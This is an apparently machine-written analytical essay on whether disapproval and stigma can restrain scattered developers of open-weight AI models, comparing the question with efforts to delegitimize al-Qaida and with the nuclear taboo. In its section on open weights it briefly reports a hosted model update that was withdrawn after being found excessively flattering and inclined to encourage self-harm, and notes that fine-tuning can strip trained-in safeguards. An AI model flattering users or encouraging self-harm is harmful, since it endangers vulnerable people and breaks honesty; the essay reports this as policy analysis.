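# Deterrence by Delegitimization: Can Norms and Stigma Restrain Scattered AI Developers?

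## What deterrence by delegitimization is and why it is proposed for AI developers

Deterrence by delegitimization is the attempt to discourage an act by weakening the beliefs, approval and status that make it seem justified or admirable. Scholars of counterterrorism developed the idea for groups such as al-Qaida, which had no territory for a state to threaten. Artificial intelligence presents a far more innocent version of the same problem, because a great many firms, research groups and individuals now train, modify or release AI models, and no common authority governs them. Most of them do nothing that anyone would want to stop. But if one is about to publish a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon, a government may have nobody to fine and nothing to block. The question is whether disapproval could help deter such releases.

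### Punishment, denial and disapproval

Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, as when the prospect of a fine keeps a driver from parking in a no-parking zone. Deterrence by denial makes an act look unlikely to succeed, as when a thief passes over a bicycle with a heavy lock because he would probably walk away with nothing. Delegitimization relies on norms, which are shared expectations upheld by approval and disapproval. No law or barrier stops people from pushing to the front of the queue in a bakery, yet most people wait because they think pushing in is unfair and would hate the looks they would get. Those looks are a mild reputational sanction, a penalty that consists of lost esteem. Among professionals, it can extend to lost invitations, jobs or collaborators.

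The threat of punishment can influence the largest AI developers to some extent, since they have offices, customers and lawyers. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require them to document how they handle risk. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and seldom prescribed particular safeguards. British and American official bodies acknowledge that restricting publication is among the strongest safeguards, but they have no clear procedure for escalating to it.

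Legal control weakens as a model passes from one developer to the next. A model may be modified several times in several countries, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it harder to decide who is accountable for a harm. Private licences are little better at controlling how models are used. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

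Denial would mean that a dangerous use fails even though the model is available. Casper and colleagues give little reason to expect this. Anyone with a copy of the model can switch off its input and output filters. Safeguards trained into the model last longer, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. This works on any model with enough data, so the realistic goal is to make tampering inconvenient.

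*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) casts doubt on whether a government could deny developers the means to build such models. It calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers can train models covertly and copy them instantly. That seems too strong, since the same paper puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars, which still keeps most people out. Its point about reputation is more troubling for delegitimization. Chemical and biological weapons carry a powerful stigma, whereas leading in AI development brings prestige and restraint looks like weakness. Anyone who tries to delegitimize a release therefore has to reverse the esteem that developers now gain.

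### What developers release, and who they are

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Özcan and colleagues avoid the more familiar term "open-source AI" because open source traditionally includes the code and data as well, and many supposedly open releases leave these out. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without data and code, people who build on a model inherit whatever its makers decided.

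Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. In Zhang's account, a developer can update safety filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the service down only until it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A website can stop offering a model, which makes it harder to find, but every existing copy goes on working. Disapproval therefore has to reach a developer before the release to keep the weights from spreading, though shaming the developer afterwards may still influence the next one.

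The best-known diffuse developers are the laboratories that train models from scratch and publish them, including Meta, Google, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claims more than 460 open models in its Qwen family and over 300,000 derivatives, which are versions modified by other people. Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts AI models for download), counts about half as many derivatives. Constellation Research quotes its count as 151,448, with some 180 to 210 added each day in the first seven months of 2026. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen was included.

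The people who make these derivatives are the hardest to describe. Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads that year, up from 17% before 2022. Some compress models to run on ordinary computers, while others adapt them to a task or a language. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that 21% of downloads went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given further general training, and another 7% to models with at least two successive rounds of changes.

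Research communities also develop AI. BigScience, a volunteer project that Hugging Face coordinated, brought together over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations to build a language model called BLOOM. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open projects, from grassroots groups to large companies. The developers' motives included wider access to AI, open science, stronger regional industries and better coverage of neglected languages. These are motives to be proud of, and a critic who calls a release shameful is often talking to people who think publishing is the decent thing to do.

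The total of two million models overstates how many are dangerous. Hugging Face reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that automated systems inflate the counts and that a company may download a model once and then serve it to many customers. The number of developers who could release something very dangerous is unknown but surely much smaller than the number of accounts. These developers are also spread across borders, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year before the March report. Their number can grow suddenly, because one capable base model gives its abilities to everyone who knows how to modify it.

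### A developer's choice

Why would disapproval matter to somebody beyond the reach of any court? A simple rule shows the conditions. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a published model. A developer releases a model if

b + sum of (w × a) > q × c

Here b is the benefit of releasing, such as revenue, users or satisfaction. The sum runs over audiences, the groups whose approval a developer may care about, such as academic peers, users, employers, a government or an online community. The developer's own conscience can count as one more audience. For each audience, a is its approval (positive) or disapproval (negative), and w is how much the developer cares about that audience's view. On the right, q is the probability of a legal or commercial penalty and c is its size.

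Suppose a developer faces no legal penalty (q × c = 0) and the benefit is 4. Academic peers disapprove strongly (a = −10), and the developer cares about them moderately (w = 0.5). The total is 4 − 5 = −1, so disapproval alone is enough to make the developer hold the model back.

Now suppose that the condemnation attracts attention, and an online community that dislikes being lectured applauds the developer for standing firm. Its approval is +6, and the developer cares about it as much as about the peers. This adds 3, which raises the total to +2, so the release goes ahead. The peers disapprove as strongly as before, but their protest prompted the applause that outweighed it. Psychologists would partly attribute this to reactance, the urge to do something because someone has forbidden it.

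A campaigner can increase disapproval but has little influence over w, the weight a developer gives to its peers' opinion. If that weight is only 0.1, the same −10 subtracts one point, and more eloquent criticism in journals won't make up the difference. Commercial laboratories also have audiences that reward speed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how the economic and reputational stakes of being first push developers to treat safety work as an obstacle. Investors, customers, and sometimes governments that see AI as a matter of national survival favor release before any critic has spoken.

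The rule is crude because it assumes that developers weigh esteem against money on a single scale. If there were a taboo, a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, developers would rule out the option without weighing it.

### The problem of numbers

Suppose now that instead of one developer, 50 are able to release a certain dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A campaign that halved each developer's chance to 1%, which would ordinarily count as a major success, would lower the monthly chance of a release to about 39% and lengthen the average wait for the first release by less than a month.

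| Each developer's monthly chance | At least one of 50 releases within a month | Mean wait for the first release | At least one releases within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 1.6 months | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 2.5 months | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 20.5 months | 45% |

Even a twentyfold reduction leaves nearly an even chance of a release within the year. Averages also overstate the campaign's effect, because developers differ and the risk depends on whichever capable developer is least swayed by it. If 49 of the 50 give up the idea entirely and the last one has a 50% chance of releasing each month, the mean wait is two months, shorter than in the second row.

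Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this problem arises even when everyone means well. In their model, each of N agents can take some step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Each agent estimates the step's value with its own random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents does so about half the time. The step is taken whenever the most optimistic agent's estimate is positive, even if the average estimate is negative. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's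 curse and note that it is worse when the step is irreversible.

A perfectly rational agent would correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, the threshold rises from zero for an agent alone to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation, so they suggest following norms instead, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". An agent might, for example, go ahead only if a majority of those able to act would agree. Biology offers a precedent. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. The case is encouraging, but the microbiologists belonged to one profession and could meet in one place.

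The remedy has a drawback, which its inventors admit. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War against what was presumably the judgement of most colleagues with access to them, and they grant that universal conformity might well have done harm over history as a whole. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the objection further, citing Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons to avoid standing out, and that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor.

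This objection is a serious one for open weights, because people usually disagree about whether a given release does net harm. Casper and colleagues credit the publication of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research on a near-frontier system possible, and a blanket norm against publication would have ruled that out. The curse is a reason for restraint when a release is harmful on balance, but it doesn't help identify which releases are. It may also understate the problem, because the model behind the curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good, as one commenter under the forum reply observed. A developer who publishes for money or fame can go ahead without making any error of judgement.

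### Prevent, delay, make safer

An attempt to restrain developers can aim to prevent a release, delay it or make it safer. An attempt that fails to prevent a release may still delay it or make it safer, so the cases that follow need to be judged by all three aims.

Prevention means that nobody able to release the model does so. As the table shows, prevention is close to hopeless when many developers are capable, unless the norm is nearly universal. It is also hard to prove that the norm prevented a release, because there is little evidence of why a release didn't happen.

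Delay is easier to achieve, but its value depends on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, defenders such as software maintainers, and opportunists with few resources. When a laboratory withholds a model, the first two groups look for substitutes by stealing a model, building their own or using a rival's release. Commey's baseline assumes that adversaries find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. If a group's average waiting time is T, the probability that it still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−t/T). This is also the share of the withheld model's usefulness that a release would add for that group. After one year, the share is about 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. For opportunists, who have few other sources, it is close to 100%. Withholding thus mainly keeps the model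 from opportunists, and it hampers defenders more than the most capable attackers. The waiting times are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy depends on the ranges chosen for them, so the analysis does not settle whether to release a model. It does show that a claim to have gained time by withholding one is incomplete without saying which groups were delayed.

Commey considers a head start useful only if selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. If deployment takes six months on average and the head start lasts six months, defenders succeed about 52% of the time at Commey's rate for adversaries. The successful campaign in the table gained only about a month, which would give a defender with the same average deployment time roughly a 15% chance of finishing.

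A developer can make a release safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, shipping the model with safeguards switched on, or releasing it in stages, with time between them to look for harm. These measures offer only partial protection. Commey assumes that safeguards deter only opportunists and that sophisticated adversaries remove them. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but that one attempt at it for gpt-oss was ineffective.

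This aim is attractive because it requires the developer to give up little. In the earlier example, the developer gains a benefit of 4 from the release and gives its peers' views a weight of w = 0.5, so their disapproval has to reach −8 to stop the release outright. Suppose the developer could instead release a filtered version that brings a benefit of 3 and that the peers do not mind. It would then do better with the filtered version once disapproval of the unfiltered one passes −2, a quarter of the pressure needed to stop the release. This holds only if the developer cares about those peers and the filtering works.

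## Al-Qaida: the case for which the theory was made

In 2006 President George W. Bush argued that terrorists could not be deterred because they "have no borders to protect, or capital to defend". American officials were meanwhile looking for other kinds of "territory" to threaten, things that terrorists might be afraid to lose, according to a New York Times report that the blogger Abu Muqawama quoted in *Deterring Terror* (2008). He first thought the idea ridiculous, but found it less crazy the more he read.

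Alex Wilner, a scholar of deterrence, turned the idea of deterrence by delegitimization into a theory in 2011. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, credits him with formulating it and counts it among four models that depart from Cold War deterrence theory. Wilner built the theory largely on the case of al-Qaida, so it makes sense to start with its record there.

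### From justification to restraint

Wilner begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's definition of deterrence as persuading a potential enemy that avoiding some course of action is in his own interest. This works when the enemy expects to lose more than he gains by acting, and under this definition the loss need not be military. Terrorists may have no territory to lose, but they care about popular sympathy, religious legitimacy and prestige.

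They also depend on justifications. Islamic law ordinarily treats suicide as a sin, so al-Qaida needed religious decrees that turned a suicide bomber into a martyr. Osama bin Laden interpreted religious texts without being a recognized scholar, but he would have lost his authority over his followers if they had found an interpretation absurd.

Wilner then observes that even very violent groups hold back from some acts, so a defender only has to strengthen scruples that already exist. For instance, a government could discourage the use of a chemical or nuclear weapon by stressing that an attack would kill Muslims along with everyone else, break religious rules, and probably lead Muslims to revolt against the group responsible. Scholars could rebut the arguments for using such a weapon.

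The criticism should come from the terrorists' own community as far as possible. After an attack, a government can publicize the harm it did and encourage people whom the group's supporters respect to condemn the attack. Pious supporters then begin to worry that they are taking part in a sin. If enough of them leave, the leaders have a reason to change their methods.

Wilner later joined Jerry Mark Long to apply this to al-Qaida's "metanarrative", the story that gives meaning to its grievances and attacks. The story is that the West is at war with Islam, and Muslims must either fight or surrender. Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, argue that the metanarrative helps al-Qaida recruit, and that the United States and its allies can weaken it by delegitimizing the ideological motives behind it. An earlier paper by Long, *Strategic Culture, Al-Qaida*, described al-Qaida as having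 become partly an idea that spread through blogs and united groups with varying degrees of independence. Al-Qaida most resembles diffuse AI developers in this respect. No leader could sign an agreement for everyone who held the idea, but an argument against it might still reach them.

For the theory to work, a critic has to persuade recruits, donors or sympathizers, and the group's leaders have to notice that they are losing support and respond by giving up some kind of violence. Evidence that people disapproved of al-Qaida, or that its leaders were annoyed, supports the early steps but doesn't show that the leaders gave up any violence in response.

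### Restraint over poisons

Wilner's most dramatic example is a plot to release hydrogen cyanide gas in the New York subway. According to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an informant called Ali told his handlers that members of a cell had travelled to New York in the autumn of 2002 and scouted locations for several remotely activated devices. They were 45 days from the attack when Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, called it off, though Ali did not know exactly why.

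The plot may have been less advanced than this. In ABC News' *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot*, law enforcement sources accept that top al-Qaida officials discussed it in 2003 but see no evidence that a cell in the United States was ready to carry it out. If it was only a plan, cancelling it took much less restraint than recalling a team from New York would have.

Even if the more alarming version is true and al-Qaida's behaviour did change, the reason for the change matters. Newsday's *Al-Qaida leader made cryptic threat on NYC* reports that American eavesdroppers intercepted a message in which Zawahiri said he was dropping the attack for "something better". Its meaning was still unclear more than six years later. Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the American government's effort to find out whether al-Qaida had weapons of mass destruction, takes the message as a sign of ambition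 in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. He found that the group's leaders showed little interest in crude poisons and wanted nuclear and large-scale biological weapons. Zawahiri ran the anthrax project himself.

Wilner's own account is close to this. He reports that Zawahiri feared the cyanide attack was "not sufficiently inspiring" and might humiliate al-Qaida. Zawahiri was worried about his organization's reputation, as the theory expects, but he wanted to protect a reputation for spectacular violence, so his worry pushed him towards a larger attack. Concern for reputation restrains people only if the audience they care about admires restraint.

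The religious rule against such weapons was easy to argue around. Mowatt-Larssen describes how bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was his Islamic duty, arguing in essence that even weapons outlawed under Islam were a justifiable means of countering American power. Ten years later Ted Gistaro, the top American intelligence analyst on terrorist groups, judged in *Assessing the Fight against al-Qaeda* (2008) that the group would not hesitate to use chemical, biological or nuclear material once it thought its capability sufficient.

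Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, is a better example of a real scruple. Wilner cites one of its leaders, Abu Shannab, who said that the use of poison was contrary to Islamic teachings. Hamas was killing civilians in large numbers with explosives at the time, so the rule restricted only the means of killing. But this is one man's statement, and Wilner does not connect it to any attack that Hamas planned and abandoned. A group with effective explosives may also have little use for poison. The scruple supports Wilner's claim that terrorists restrain themselves in some respects, but because no defender brought it about, it is not evidence that outsiders can increase that restraint.

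Wilner's discussion of denial includes a clear change in behaviour. When Palestinian groups began sending suicide bombers into Israeli cafés and bus stations during the uprising of 2000 to 2005, Israel put guards at the doors and barriers around the stations. The attackers turned to police and military checkpoints, and in time the groups sent fewer bombers. Other measures may have contributed, but the change visibly followed the new obstacles, and the examples of moral restraint show no such sequence.

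### Zarqawi and the Amman bombings

In a letter dated July 2005, Zawahiri tried to restrain an ally, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaida in Iraq. He warned that Zarqawi's brutality was alienating the Arab and Muslim public on whose support al-Qaida depended. In November, Zarqawi's suicide bombers struck three hotels in Amman, Jordan, and killed about 60 people, most of them Muslim Jordanians.

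Few people were better placed to criticize Zarqawi than Zawahiri, who shared his cause and outranked him in the movement. Four months later, the criticism had made no visible difference. Zarqawi had his own war to run and thousands of admirers, and in terms of the simple rule in the previous section, he probably gave little weight to Zawahiri's opinion.

The Jordanian public reacted far more strongly. Crowds denounced Zarqawi, and residents of his home town called for his death. Surveys by the Pew Research Center suggest that the anger extended beyond the protesters. About 60% of Jordanian Muslims expressed some confidence in bin Laden in the spring of 2005, and about a quarter did a year later. Two surveys cannot isolate the effect of one event, and some people may have become less willing to admit their sympathies to an interviewer after an attack in their own capital. But a fall of that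 size within a year is hard to explain without the bombings.

To illustrate how such a fall would affect the supply of bombers, suppose that a country has 3 million adults and that one in every 100,000 of bin Laden's supporters would take part in an attack. If support falls from 60% to 24%, the number of willing participants falls from 18 to about seven. That is a great improvement, but seven people are still enough to bomb several hotels. The number would also fall this far only if the most committed supporters left as readily as the others, and the people who change their survey answers after a massacre are probably the ones who were least likely to carry out the next.

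Al-Qaida and its affiliates also did not become noticeably more careful about killing Muslims. Gistaro counted more than 9,500 noncombatant victims of extremist violence in Muslim countries in 2007. That December, al-Qaida's North African branch set off two car bombs in Algiers, including one at a United Nations building that killed nearly 70 people. Jamestown Foundation's *Rumors of al-Qaeda's Death May Be Highly Exaggerated* quotes an estimate that al-Qaida's suicide bombers had killed more than 10,000 Iraqis, most of them targeted simply for being Shia. The bombers had recently also begun to attack Sunnis who opposed them.

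The anger did hurt al-Qaida in another way. The American Interest's *Ending al Qaeda* (2011) argues that al-Qaida's arrogance and contempt towards the Iraqi Sunnis among whom it lived provoked them into an uprising. The Sunnis fought al-Qaida rather than shaming it into restraint. Disapproval can thus be powerful when the people who disapprove have weapons or can inform the police, but it then works by leading to punishment and denial. Most people who object to a model release have no such means, and this case does not show whether disapproval would work without them.

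### The scholars turn

Two years after Amman, al-Qaida faced criticism from people whose approval it had once claimed. The most important was Sayyid Imam Sharif, better known as Dr Fadl, a former leader of Egyptian Islamic Jihad who had once saved bin Laden's life. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ideological Conflict Puts Al Qaeda on the Defensive*, one expert called him the greatest authority for all the jihadist Salafist groups, which use a strict reading of early Islam to justify armed struggle. In a November 2007 book, Fadl declared that killing civilians, including Christians and Jews, was forbidden and that al-Qaida's war on the West was illegitimate. He also rejected takfir, the practice of declaring other Muslims apostates, which al-Qaida's allies used to justify killing them.

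The journalist Lawrence Wright judged that Fadl had undermined "the entire intellectual framework of jihadist warfare". Zawahiri evidently took the threat seriously. *Al-Qaida 'defensive' on ideology* (Waterman, 2008) reports that he published a 188-page rebuttal in March 2008 and the next month answered questions that supporters and others had posed online, many of them about attacks on civilians. He conceded very little, writing that if any innocent people had died, it was by unintentional error or out of necessity, as when an enemy used human shields.

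That is a change in what al-Qaida said. Zawahiri accepted that he owed his followers a justification, and even that one should not kill the innocent, but he defined the victims so that this principle did not apply to them. Neither Wilner nor Waterman identifies an attack that al-Qaida called off because of Fadl.

A second critic, the Saudi cleric Salman al-Awdah, had preached against the presence of American troops in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s and was an early inspiration for bin Laden. In an open letter of September 2007, he accused bin Laden of responsibility for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of innocent people and asked whether he was happy to meet God with such a burden. "I don't expect a positive effect on bin Laden," al-Awdah explained, adding that the message was for bin Laden's followers.

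Delegitimization is more plausible as a way to reduce the number of new participants than as a way to reform existing ones. Bin Laden had staked his life and reputation on his cause, and nobody could expect a letter to change his mind. A young man considering joining him, or a merchant considering a donation, had much less to give up by changing course. But success in discouraging new participants is much harder to observe, because a person who decides against joining al-Qaida rarely announces it.

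Michael Jacobson of the Washington Institute told Waterman at the time that "we don't know what effect this is having on recruitment". Stephen Ulph of the Jamestown Foundation said al-Qaida had been born in a pamphlet war with other extremists and was used to defending itself. He thought it was facing a bit more criticism, but that its leaders were "hardly on the run".

Wilner gives more weight to the claim that by 2008 the criticism had compelled al-Qaida to spend half its airtime defending its legitimacy. The claim goes back to Gistaro's speech of 12 August 2008, which put the share at "nearly half" of senior leaders' airtime that year. This figure measures what the leaders talked about, and time spent answering critics presumably left less for recruitment. However, Gistaro said in the same speech that over the past year al-Qaida had maintained or strengthened key elements of its capability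 to attack the United States. He said it had replaced the lieutenants it had lost and was training people for attacks in the West, and that its intention to attack America was undiminished. He also credited improved security with making the United States a harder target. He reported setbacks in Iraq and damage by America's allies to al-Qaida's networks in the Middle East, but he did not attribute either to the scholars' criticism.

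After the attacks of September 2001, some critics rebuked bin Laden for neglecting religious formalities, saying he had not given the Americans sufficient warning or an opportunity to convert to Islam. In a video of September 2007, he called on Americans to convert and warned that the alternative was to "continue to escalate the killing". Whether or not he had these critics in mind, the example shows the danger of a norm that people can satisfy with a gesture, since he could fully meet the objection without sparing anyone.

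### What weakened al-Qaida, and what followed it

Gerges, in *Al Qaeda End of the Road*, has a simpler explanation for al-Qaida's later decline than delegitimization, which a supporter of the theory might credit. He says the decline began immediately after the September 2001 attacks, when the American invasion drove the leaders out of Afghanistan. They scattered into countries that mostly did not want them, where local security services rounded up their men and competed to prove their cooperation to the Americans. By the time he wrote, the leadership relied increasingly on inexperienced freelancers and unskilled recruits.

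The shortage of good recruits fits both explanations. Able volunteers may have stayed away because al-Qaida disgusted them, or because joining it had become likely to get them killed. These causes also overlap, since governments can more easily arrest people the public has come to hate. We therefore can't tell from one organization's record how much each cause mattered.

The effect of a message against an extremist narrative is easier to measure in an experiment, which compares people who saw the message with others who did not. Governments had been paying for such counter-narratives long before there was much evidence about them. *Al Qaeda's Single Narrative* (Schmid, 2014) quotes the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which admitted in a study that the term covered a wide range of activities and that understanding of what worked was "still poor". In 2020 the Campbell Collaboration published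 a systematic review by Sarah Carthy and colleagues, who pooled the available experiments. They found that counter-narratives had small effects on some attitudes associated with radicalization, such as hostility towards outsiders, but found no evidence that counter-narratives reduced people's intention to act violently.

That last result is close to what we would expect from the al-Qaida episodes. It is weaker than it may sound, though, because volunteers in an experiment seldom intend to act violently, so there is little intent to reduce. A short message from researchers is also a poor imitation of a public attack by a movement's leading scholar.

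The rise of Islamic State is a more serious problem for the theory. The group grew out of Zarqawi's organization in Iraq. In February 2014 al-Qaida's leadership, by then under Zawahiri, publicly disowned it. In June the group captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, proclaimed a caliphate, and went on to attract recruits from around the world with videos of the kind of brutality Zawahiri had complained about in 2005.

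Islamic State was already growing when al-Qaida broke with it. Ehrenfeld and Jenkins (2014), in *Al Qaeda and the U.S. Intelligence*, cite State Department figures that terrorist attacks worldwide rose by 43% in 2013 and killed almost 18,000 people. They attribute the rise largely to al-Qaida and its affiliates, among which they still count the future Islamic State. The break therefore did not cause the group's growth, but it did nothing obvious to stop it. This was arguably an imperfect test, because al-Qaida objected to the group's disobedience as much as its cruelty. But most recruits surely knew that senior jihadists condemned the group, and they joined anyway, some probably because of the conduct being condemned. Conquering territory gave the group prestige that al-Qaida's disapproval could not take away.

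Long and Wilner's article appeared that same summer. A campaign that persuades people one organization has betrayed its cause may leave the cause intact for a more violent competitor to take up. This is presumably why they wanted to attack the ideological motives behind the metanarrative as well as the conduct of those who invoked it. Attacking those motives is a much larger task than publicizing a massacre.

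### Persuasion or deterrence?

Some scholars doubt that any of this is deterrence. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation argued in 2002 that deterrence was the wrong concept for dealing with terrorism because it was "too limiting and too naïve". They preferred the broader concept of influence, which includes deterrence. On this view, a cleric who convinces a young man that suicide bombing is a sin has persuaded him, and describing this in the language of nuclear strategy only causes confusion.

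Wilner replies that Davis and Jenkins define deterrence narrowly and then reject it for being narrow. He argues that all deterrence is an attempt to influence an opponent's decision, and that threats are only the most familiar way to do it. Other scholars had already argued that rewards for restraint logically belong within the theory. If a defender can deter by rewarding restraint, Wilner sees no reason to exclude making action less morally appealing. Sin agrees with Wilner but asks scholars to specify whom they want to deter, from what, and by which mechanism.

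Wilner's reply seems right about people who fear disgrace but wrong about people whose beliefs have changed. A bomber who still thinks an attack on a hotel would be justified, but calls it off because his community would disown him, is responding to an expected penalty, just as he would to the prospect of prison. It is fair to call this deterrence. If he has instead come to believe the attack would be wrong, he has no penalty to weigh, and persuasion describes the change better. The distinction matters in practice because a person who fears only disgrace may act in secret or look for a more approving audience. Changing his beliefs would remove both risks, but it is harder to do.

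Wilner acknowledges two further difficulties. The first is that deterrence assumes an opponent who complies will be left in peace, but the United States had vowed to crush al-Qaida whatever it did. A leader who expects the same treatment either way has little to gain from restraint. Critics of AI developers can avoid this mistake by acknowledging restraint when they see it. The second is that successful deterrence leaves little evidence. Proving it requires showing that somebody intended to attack and that the defender's efforts changed his mind. Wilner suggests looking for shifts in a group's statements, recruitment and tactics. Shifts in statements are much the easiest to find, which may be why the case for delegitimization relies on them so heavily.

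Sin's request for precision helps make the claim more modest. He distinguishes deterring terrorism as a tactic, such as a particular kind of attack, from deterring it as a strategy, which means getting a group to give up terrorism as its main method. Nothing in al-Qaida's record suggests that disapproval could deter the strategy. Deterring a tactic is more credible, because a group can stop using poison or bombing weddings without abandoning its cause, and may even welcome an excuse to stop.

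### The trouble with an enemy's endorsement

All the critics who most worried al-Qaida came from within or near its own movement. Fadl had written the doctrine that its members studied, and al-Awdah had opposed American troops before bin Laden was famous. Nobody could dismiss them as ignorant of Islam or friendly to Washington. Zawahiri's long rebuttal is the best evidence that such critics carry the most weight, but it is indirect, because it shows that he feared their criticism, not that his followers believed it.

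Fadl's great weakness was that he was a prisoner of the Egyptian state, and he faxed his treatise to Arab newspapers from jail. Zawahiri asked in a video whether Egyptian cells now had fax machines, and wondered whether they were "connected to the same line as the electric-shock machines". The joke was effective because anyone who suspected that Fadl's jailers had forced him to write the treatise could ignore its argument, so Zawahiri didn't have to refute it. Wright thought the sarcasm was perhaps meant to calm anxious al-Qaida insiders, who presumably had the most reason to want an excuse to ignore the treatise.

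This creates a problem for a government that follows Wilner's advice. He recommends that defenders amplify religious criticism, and at one point that they compel scholars to contradict the justifications for using weapons of mass destruction, but a scholar whom a government has visibly compelled is of little use to it. Officials can do similar damage by publicly welcoming the criticism. Pincus (2008) reported one example in *U.S., Allies See Progress in Selling Al-Qaeda As an Enemy*. In April 2008, the top White House terrorism expert said that more and more Muslim clerics and scholars were questioning al-Qaida's program, and linked this to an American and allied effort to show that bin Laden's network was killing Muslims. The observation may have been accurate, but it gave al-Qaida a quotation it could use to portray any of those clerics as part of an American campaign.

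Outsiders can still supply facts. Jordanians did not need to trust the United States to know who had died in the hotels of Amman, and a government that documents such killings gives independent critics evidence they can use in their own words. But it cannot create those critics. It has to wait for someone like al-Awdah to speak for his own reasons, and then avoid praising him for it. An AI company that condemns a competitor's release has the same difficulty, though its motive is commercial rather than military.

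## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: how a taboo forms and how it breaks

Campaigns against particular weapons have a better record than the campaign against al-Qaida. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and most armies gave up poison gas after the First World War. Some scholars attribute much of this restraint to taboos, which rule an act out before anyone weighs its benefits. A taboo on dangerous AI releases would therefore be worth far more than ordinary disapproval. But the weapons taboos took decades to form, and several governments and one religious sect ignored them.

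### How the atomic bomb acquired a stigma

In 1945 the atomic bomb carried no particular stigma. About 86% of Americans approved of its use against Japan, and most American leaders saw it as an extension of the bombing they were already doing. The US firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately in Hiroshima.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald tries to explain what changed in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). She defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, not just the fact of non-use. She calls it a "bright line" norm because people expect any use of nuclear weapons to bring about a new and unimaginably dangerous world.

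Before a taboo could form, people had to see the bomb as a separate kind of weapon. President Truman, who had ordered the atomic attacks, halted further ones the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the weapons under a civilian commission instead of the military. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic weapons and lethal chemical and biological ones.

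Mass protest followed in 1950, when a communist-led peace council launched a petition to ban the bomb that collected 500 million signatures. The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in discrediting a weapon in which America led, but the petition also appealed to many people without that motive. The movement grew after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. By then scientists had found radioactive strontium from earlier tests in milk products, and campaigners taught the public to think of the bomb less as a large explosive and more as a poison.

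The American government resisted the taboo. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States must somehow "remove the taboo" from nuclear weapons. For about five years he argued that small, tactical ones were ordinary munitions, while the armed forces wrote them into their plans. By 1957 he had conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept them. This is the most convincing part of Tannenwald's case, because such a long campaign against the norm suggests that it existed. It also shows that weaker states and private citizens can help to create a norm that the strongest country opposes.

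Treaties strengthened the taboo from the 1960s onwards, and each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike became a precedent for the next. Tannenwald also thinks luck may have played a part, since the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

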